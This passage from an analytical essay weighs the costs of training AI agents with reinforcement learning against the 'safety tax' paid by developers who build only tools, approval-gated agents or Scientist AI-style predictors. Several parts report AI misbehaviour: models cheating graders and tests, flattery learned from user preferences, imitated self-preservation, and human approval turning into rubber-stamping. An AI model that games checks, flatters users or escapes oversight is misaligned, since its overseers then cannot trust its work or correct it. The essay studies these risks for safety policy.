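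Human screening doesn't reliably prevent these faults. OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already checked, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data companies. The same report says that Chinese developers have begun to measure the return on the data they buy and to blacklist poor suppliers.

### The market

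Nobody has published a reliable total for spending on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, a wider category that also includes labelled examples and ratings of answers.

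The revenue of data companies gives some idea of how much labour is involved. Mercor, one of the largest, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to a financial document cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be around $410 million in six months, though this covers more than environments. A manager at Scale AI, another seller, said RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

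ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, and only part of that is environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a matching Forbes figure of $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese laboratories. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The Forbes figure covers data labelling in general, and no separate amount for environments is available.

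硅星人 reports price quotes for recordings of people at work: 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an app, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work.

Sellers have published little about what buyers get for their money. Mercor claims, according to EconoTimes, that training on 1,928 of its tasks raised a large Qwen model's score on a separate benchmark from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million, excluding computing costs. That would be about $34,000 to $345,000 per percentage point gained.

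Several developers can share these costs. A company that has built an imitation of PowerPoint can sell more copies at almost no extra cost, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs buy the same products as American labs because they know those products work. A buyer can also reuse an environment to train later models until they can solve all its tasks. As with distillation, the average cost across the field can be much lower than the first developer's cost.

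### Experiments before the final run

Environments are still a small expense next to computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Most such spending doesn't go on training the models that a company releases, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, another Epoch AI analysis:

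| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For every dollar OpenAI spends on a final training run, it spends more than nine on experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. The $294,000 figure for DeepSeek-R1 excludes such costs.

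These shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the computing behind several models. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The figures raise the estimated cost of both passive and agentic training, but because they combine pretraining with everything after it, they don't show which needs more experiments. Agentic training does require some experiments that passive training doesn't, since a developer has to find out which environments improve the model and which ones the model can cheat.

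### Checkable but not repeatable

Some work is hard to turn into an environment, however much is spent. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the work must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", which means that many copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Coding meets both conditions, and it is grindable because every agent can have its own copy of the repository.

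Using websites meets only one of these conditions. Anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would notice and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why computer use has progressed more slowly than coding, although there is also less suitable pretraining data for computer use. Developers can instead train agents on an imitation of the shop, at the prices given above.

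No one can build an equally good imitation of a court case. A verdict may arrive years after the decisions that led to it, and a lawyer can't try the same case again before the same jury with one argument changed. Sixteen attempts at running a business would require sixteen real companies, which would compete for customers or start in different conditions. If one made a profit, its owner would still have to work out which of thousands of decisions led to the profit.

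Laboratories are betting that they won't need such attempts, because a model trained in enough different environments will learn general skills such as planning and recovering from mistakes. Xiaomi's finding that practice at coding also improved other abilities partly supports this. The Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens", but that it has fundamental limits. Dwarkesh Patel considers the question open. If general skills carry over, environments for coding and office work may be enough. If they don't, agentic training in data centres will remain cheapest in the fields that are easiest to copy.

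### Environments built by models

Having models build the environments can reduce the labour. He and colleagues got theirs for $4.10 each using AWM, a system that writes environments as working programs. Adding these to real environments helped until there were about nine artificial ones for every real one, after which results were worse than with real environments alone. The limit was about three to one for artificial tasks and 1.4 to one for artificial records of attempts. He and colleagues suggest that the limit is higher for programs because a computer runs them at every step, which exposes many errors.

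The method still needs some real environments, and a working imitation may not resemble the real product. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many people "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". But better coding agents should make better imitations, and rebuilding a complex application is a good training task for them. Dwarkesh Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can rebuild applications well. The price of office environments could then fall sharply, but the price of a realistic jury might not, because a model can write the courtroom software without knowing how the jurors would react.

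### Simulated experience

A developer can also replace the environment with a language model that predicts the environment's responses. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained such a simulator, DreamGym, on records of agents using websites and other software. When an agent clicks a button, the simulator reasons about what should happen and writes a description of the next page. At the end of the task, it grades whether the agent succeeded. It also generates new tasks from those the agent solves only some of the time.

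The results for an agent with 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, were:

| Where the agent trained | Steps in the original environment | Online shopping | Household tasks | Realistic websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Simulator, then original | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Starting in the simulator gave the best results in all three columns and used a sixteenth as many real steps. On the realistic websites, training took between a fifth and a third as much time and compute as ordinary RL, but success was still rare. The zero in the table does not count the recorded steps the simulator learned from.

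DreamGym mixes active and passive learning. The agent learns from its own actions, but a model that learned passively from someone else's records predicts the consequences. This suits familiar websites, where existing records show what most buttons do. The model can't reveal how a new program behaves if neither those records nor its pretraining data contain the answer.

### Learning on the job

Real use shows the consequences of a model's actions, which developers have to guess when they build a simulator. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes on serving users, and almost none of that work improves the model. Yet it shows what people want done, which mistakes the model makes and how particular organisations work. Developers also don't have to build a simulation of a business that already uses the model.

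Kourabi and Patel credit data from users with allowing the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf to train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. They give no measurement of how much the data contributed, and Cursor also relied on a strong open base model and many artificial tasks.

Users are also unreliable graders. Patel and Kourabi attribute the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to RL on users' preferences, because users had rewarded answers that pleased them. Each real situation also occurs only once, so the model can't make sixteen attempts at it and compare the results. Deployment could remove much of the cost of building environments, but developers need methods that learn from far fewer attempts than today's RL to make full use of it.

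## How large a safety tax would a tool-only developer pay?

The safety tax on a tool-only developer is what it loses by never training agents, minus what it saves. Its models may be unable to do some things, or may need more computing or human time to do them. But the developer doesn't have to build imitation websites, wait for thousands of test suites to run, or repair graders that a model has learned to exploit.

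### Two measures of the tax

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea of a safety tax, also called an alignment tax, in his April 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial explains that the extra cost of a safe system can be developers' time, computing or lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to choose the unsafe system, and if it is so high that the safe system is useless, hardly anybody will choose the safe one. For anything in between, Christiano saw two responses, persuading companies and governments to pay the tax or finding ways to reduce it.

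The tax for a tool-only developer has two natural definitions. One is the extra cost of reaching the same performance. If $C_R(v)$ is again the least total cost of reaching performance v by route R, this is

$$\frac{C_{\text{tool}}(v)}{C_{\text{agent}}(v)} - 1.$$

The tax can also be measured as the performance lost at the same cost, or $V_{\text{agent}}(c) - V_{\text{tool}}(c)$, where $V_R(c)$ is the best performance that route R can reach at total cost c. Suppose that for $10 million an agent scores 70% on a test and a tool scores 64%, and that a tool would need $15 million to reach 70%. The tax is 50% in cost or 6 percentage points in performance. If no tool could reach 70% at any price, the tax in cost would be infinite, but the loss in performance might be only 6 points.

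Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team when *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* appeared, converts lost performance into cost by asking how much more computing the safer model needs in use to catch up. A model that always needs two attempts where its rival needs one pays a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks and one at the rest, it uses $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.3$ times as much computing, so the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first of the four attempts as extra.)

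Leike counts development expenses and delay as separate taxes, and AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* likewise distinguishes performance, cost and date. Delay can matter even when development costs little. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions well, although it later cut this to about three months by reusing data and code.

A safety tax can also be negative. Those nine months produced InstructGPT, and people preferred a version of it with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

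### What "tool-only" forbids

The size of the tax depends on which rule the developer adopts. Four are worth comparing:

| Policy | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | Passive training on ordinary text and demonstrations | The model answers and people act |
| Reasoning RL | The same, plus RL on written solutions | The model answers and people act |
| Agents' records | Passive training that includes logs of other systems' actions | The model proposes actions and people carry them out |
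| Approval | Everything, including agentic RL | The model carries out an action only after a person approves it |

A developer could combine reasoning RL with training on agents' records. The approval policy is the loosest because it restricts only what the system does after training.

### Giving up reinforcement learning

Refusing all RL saves little money and loses a lot of ability in some subjects. Turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 added only about 5% to the cost and brought large gains in mathematics, but much smaller ones in software repair and factual recall. A developer can avoid much of the loss by training its model to imitate a reasoning model's written solutions, but only if a better model exists to imitate.

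The policy also forbids RL on people's preferences, which is part of the usual way of making chatbots helpful and was used to train InstructGPT. Leike describes purely pretrained models as hard to control because they aren't trying to help. Supervised fine-tuning partly fixes this, but users of a model without any RL would probably spend more time rewording requests and checking answers.

The main safety benefit is that training never rewards the model for the effects of what it writes, so it can't learn to cheat a grader or flatter a rater. But the model may still pick up goals. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio points out in his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that people with goals wrote the text that models imitate, and that self-preservation is a common theme in it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* similarly notes that GPT-3 could play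 the part of an agent after pretraining alone.

### Paying in use instead

A reasoning model can make up for less RL by using more compute on each answer. Ord estimates that ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as three times as much compute per answer. We can use this ratio to work out when a developer would save money by forgoing further RL.

Suppose pretraining has cost 100 units and RL 1, for a total of 101. Raising RL tenfold would cost another 9. Let U be what a rival that takes this step spends on answering users. A developer that skips it has to spend 3U to give equally good answers, which is 2U more. Skipping the step therefore saves money only if

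$$2U < 9, \quad\text{or}\quad U < 4.5.$$

Now suppose RL has caught up with pretraining, so that each has cost 50 units and the total is 100. The next tenfold increase takes RL from 50 to 500 and costs 450, which raises the threshold to 225. The table shows both cases for a rival that spends 100 units on answers:

| | RL at 1% of pretraining | RL equal to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training so far | 101 | 100 |
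| Cost of ten times as much RL | 9 | 450 |
| Refusing saves money if U is below | 4.5 | 225 |
| Total cost with the extra RL | 210 | 650 |
| Total cost without it, at equal performance | 401 | 400 |
| Tax for refusing | 91% | −38% |

So the same refusal nearly doubles the developer's costs in the early case and cuts them by more than a third in the late one. The saving disappears if the product is popular enough, and with 300 units of spending on answers, refusing the late step would raise costs by 18%. Ord observes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, which puts them far above the early threshold but not necessarily above the late one.

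The ratio of ten to three comes from a handful of charts, nearly all of them about OpenAI's reasoning models, and Epoch AI doubts that these are enough to establish it. The thresholds are sensitive to this ratio. If better methods made RL twice as productive, ten times as much RL would be worth ten times as much computing when the model is used. Refusing the late step would then cost 9U more instead of 2U, and the threshold would fall from 225 to 50.

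The calculation fits a developer that stops adding RL better than one that never uses it, because a model that has had no RL, and hasn't been trained to imitate a model that has, gains much less from longer answers. The calculation also covers only reasoning, and more thinking can't replace agentic RL on tasks where the model has to find out how an unfamiliar program behaves.

### Keeping reasoning, refusing agents

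A developer that uses reasoning RL but trains no agents keeps the cheap early gains and avoids paying for most environments. At the end of 2025, this approach sacrificed little mathematical ability, since DeepSeek's Speciale matched Gemini 3 Pro in reasoning after RL on reasoning data alone.

The loss in software is harder to estimate. Before Moonshot's researchers turned Kimi-Dev into an agent, it had to write 40 corrections and 40 tests for each problem to reach 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified. By Leike's method, matching an agent that scores 60.4% in one attempt could mean a tax of up to 3,900% in computing. The true figure would be much lower, because Kimi-Dev's 40 short answers replace the many rounds of reading files and running commands in an agent's single attempt.

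A program also ran Kimi-Dev's tests automatically. A strict rule against actions would require a person to start the tests, although one decision could cover the whole batch. Karnofsky's original proposal allowed a few approved actions of this kind.

A tool-only developer risks losing the most on tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last. A person can still run the model's commands and return the results. The software tasks that He and colleagues measured took an average of 18 steps, so if each step takes the person 20 seconds, that adds six minutes. This delay matters little for a repair that would have taken an engineer an afternoon, but it would be far too long if the model needed to try thousands of variations. The model may also use the results less well than an agent would, because it was not trained to respond to them.

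The remaining safety benefit of reasoning RL is that the model gets no practice at changing things outside itself to earn a reward. Bengio separates reasoning RL from agentic training for this reason, but he describes both as trial and error and warns that a system trained this way keeps behaving as if it will be rewarded. A reasoning model can also exploit a faulty answer checker, though it has less to exploit than an agent with access to files and commands.

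### Learning from other systems' actions

For a developer catching up with others, training on records of agents' work can be cheaper than agentic RL and just as effective. SERA slightly outscored DeepSWE, which was trained with agentic RL, for less than a tenth of the cost, so the safety tax was negative at that level of ability.

Xiaomi's results suggest that a developer who stops there loses a few points in software repair and customer service, and nothing in web research. A developer without agents of its own may lose more, because Xiaomi's supervised data included answers from earlier specialist models trained with RL.

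A tool-only developer's model may lose more in reliability than in the range of tasks it can do, since RL after imitation mainly made the OpenForge agent more consistent. A less reliable tool makes more work for the people who check its proposals.

Imitation can also narrow what a model tries, as it did in the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues. The imitator largely replaced the original model's search habits with those of the experts. About 98% of its search sequences were ones the original model had never produced for the same question, compared with 84% for the RL-trained agent.

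### Is the result still a tool?

Under the definition based on use, a model trained on agents' records is a tool as long as people carry out every action. But the developer, a customer or a thief could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that executes whatever it proposes. It can also take little training to turn a tool into a competent agent. About 5,000 records were enough for Kimi-Dev.

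An overview from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, treats a system's available actions and its pursuit of goals as separate ingredients of agency. The tool-only rule removes the actions but not any goals that the records may have passed on. If a teacher cheated to pass its tests and the developer kept the run as a success, the student learns to propose the same trick.

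A developer can use the same log to train a model to predict the agent's next command, as in SERA, or the computer's reply, as in the ECHO experiments. An engineer could use a model trained only to predict replies to check what a command would probably do, but the model hasn't learned which command to choose. This makes it further from being an agent than a model trained to predict commands, but also less useful to someone who wants a bug fixed.

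Training a student only on successful runs selects behaviour by its consequences, much as RL does, even though the student never acts. A cautious developer could keep the failures as well. In SERA, this would have sacrificed little capability, because students learned as much from unchecked repairs as from checked ones, at least while they were still learning the basics.

### Training an agent and approving its actions

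Under the approval policy, the developer trains exactly as its rivals do, so the training tax is zero. The whole safety tax comes from having a person approve the actions.

Gwern uses Amdahl's law to explain why this tax grows. As one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up more of the total time, so speeding that part up further helps less. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed.

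The same thing happens with the 18-step software task. Suppose the agent needs 30 minutes on its own and a person takes 20 seconds to approve each step. The approvals add 6 minutes, or 20%. If the next model does the work in 3 minutes, the same approvals triple the total time to 9 minutes. At $60 an hour, the person's time costs $6 per task in both cases, while the cost of computing is likely to fall.

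People may also make the results worse. Gwern describes a form of chess in which a person and a program play as a team. At first the people chose most of the moves themselves, but later they picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

Requiring approval prevents a harmful action only if the person recognises that it is harmful, and people are less likely to check carefully when requests are frequent. Users of SWE-1.6 had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a system, and cites signs that the pilots who oversee American military drones were starting to approve actions without scrutiny. Asking for approval of finished work instead of every command would reduce the burden, but the agent would act unsupervised until it finished.

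The developer loses all the safety benefits of avoiding agentic RL, because its model has had as much practice at pursuing rewards as competing models have. The developer can at least avoid rewarding the model for winning approval. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes between advice optimised for what happens after the system gives it and advice optimised for what would happen if someone followed it. Manipulating the client into accepting the advice can raise the system's score under the first objective but not under the second.

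### Can bounded services compete?

Gwern predicts that tools will be less intelligent than agents as well as more expensive. A market of tool builders would then be even less stable than people had thought, because any developer could gain on both counts by switching to agents.

Drexler argues that the pressure to build powerful, open-ended agents is weaker than it looks. People value AI for what it does for them, such as translating a book, designing a spacecraft or driving a car, and these tasks all have limits. More generally, customers need the ability to obtain new services, and a collection of specialised systems could supply it by automating AI development, without any single system having to pursue goals of its own in the world.

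Drexler's proposal is only partly a defence of tools. He allows RL and counts agents among the services, so a self-driving car qualifies as one. The proposal limits the scope and duration of a system's goals, but lets the system take some actions itself. A developer could follow it and still train agents for customer service or software repair.

Drexler thought it implausible that RL on a single system would be the best way to teach both conversation and driving, and expected developers to combine specialised parts. Evidence since 2019 is mixed. Xiaomi trained separate specialists, which fits that expectation, but then merged them into one general model. The leading models of 2026 are also general.

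On human approval, Drexler divides decisions by how quickly someone has to make them. Speed is an advantage in missile defence and trading, so competition pushes people to hand over control. Strategy usually allows time to think, and an AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can just as well give a person a list of excellent options. If this is right, requiring human approval would slow a company's server maintenance far more than its annual planning, because a maintenance agent may take thousands of small steps a day.

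Sharing experience between agents could also reduce the human time needed for supervision. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 kinds of situation in which it needs five minutes of human advice. One agent alone would need 83 hours of advice. If 10,000 agents share what they learn, that falls to 30 seconds per agent. This saves time only because agents don't ask again about situations they have already learned to handle, so a developer that requires human approval for every action wouldn't benefit.

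Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and that having such services would make the agents easier to build. The low safety tax therefore comes with weaker protection than a strict tool-only rule would give.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter design called Scientist AI. Its central system only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Their July 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gives a detailed safety argument for it.

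In the first of the design's three stages, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If an author writes on a web page that a medicine works, the software records that the author said so on that date, and the system has to work out whether the medicine works. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts from the start. The aim is for the system to explain what people write instead of imitating it, so that it doesn't adopt their goals.

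The predictor then learns to give each statement the probability that the data justify. It can answer immediately, or generate several explanations, estimate the probability of each and average over them. Once the predictor is deployed, separate software checks whether releasing an answer would raise the risk of specified harms too much, and withholds the answer if so.

Scientist AI's training must never reward the predictor for what its answers cause. This rules out agentic RL and choosing between versions of the model by how well things turned out after their release. But developers may record the consequences of past answers and add them to the data for a later training run. Scientist AI can therefore learn from experience passively, as a model trained on agents' records does, with a delay between rounds.

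Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors that fit the data equally well, before training makes some more likely than others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The paper doesn't measure either quantity, but it argues that both are small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which few predictors would give by accident and which training never rewards.

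The proof covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, unintentional errors, limits on computing or the safety of any agent that uses the predictor. For example, a program could act as an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor which action is most likely to succeed and then taking it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", meaning that training the predictor to be more accurate also makes it safer. The predictor could still cost more than an ordinary model of equal ability. The paper sets requirements for the software that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm for it, and rewriting trillions of tokens would take a lot of computing. Averaging over explanations requires more computing for each answer, and tasks go undone when the predictor withholds an answer. LawZero hasn't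 published enough to quantify any of this.

The project is at an early stage. LawZero received computing power from Nvidia in July to train and test parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that the first working products should appear in 2027. These products will estimate the risk of actions that other companies' agents propose and block the most dangerous ones.

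As a guardrail, Scientist AI wouldn't replace agents, so the tax would be the extra computing needed to check them. When LawZero was launched, Bengio said such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If each check took as much computing as the action it checked, the tax on running the agent would be 100%. It could be lower, because a model reads an action faster than another model writes it, or higher if the guardrail had to consider many explanations. A program could still approve actions much faster than a person could.

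### Who would pay?

A follower that copies other developers' agents may pay no safety tax if it builds only tools. It can copy the same records as a follower that builds agents, so its training costs no more, and then leave the actions to its users. Its customers may miss having those actions automated.

The leading developer has nobody to copy, so if it gives up agentic RL, it has to make progress through pretraining and reasoning RL, or do without some abilities. By Ord's ratios, a company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining would do better to put its next dollar into pretraining anyway, so the loss might be modest in subjects with plenty of useful text left. The loss would be largest for long tasks in software that no text describes.

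The developers with the most capable, and presumably most dangerous, models would therefore lose the most by adopting the policy. Competition makes that loss harder to accept. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model.

The tax matters less when the developer isn't selling the model's work. In Leike's example, a company uses AI for safety research that would cost 1% as much as developing a new model. A tax of 1,000% raises this to 11%, which the company could still afford. A tool that does safety research or checks other systems can therefore be much less efficient than an agent and still be worth building.

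Governments or donors could also pay the tax. Bengio hopes that a successful demonstration will persuade them, or the AI companies, to fund a Scientist AI as large as the leading models. TRT World reported that LawZero started with $30 million. OpenAI's research computing alone cost $5 billion in 2024, more than 160 times as much.

A rule that stopped every developer from training agents would remove the competitive disadvantage, but tool builders can learn cheaply from agents' records only because somebody else trains the agents. The existing records would remain useful for a while, but nobody would produce new ones from more capable agents. Each developer would then face the leader's tax, even if it had faced none as a follower.
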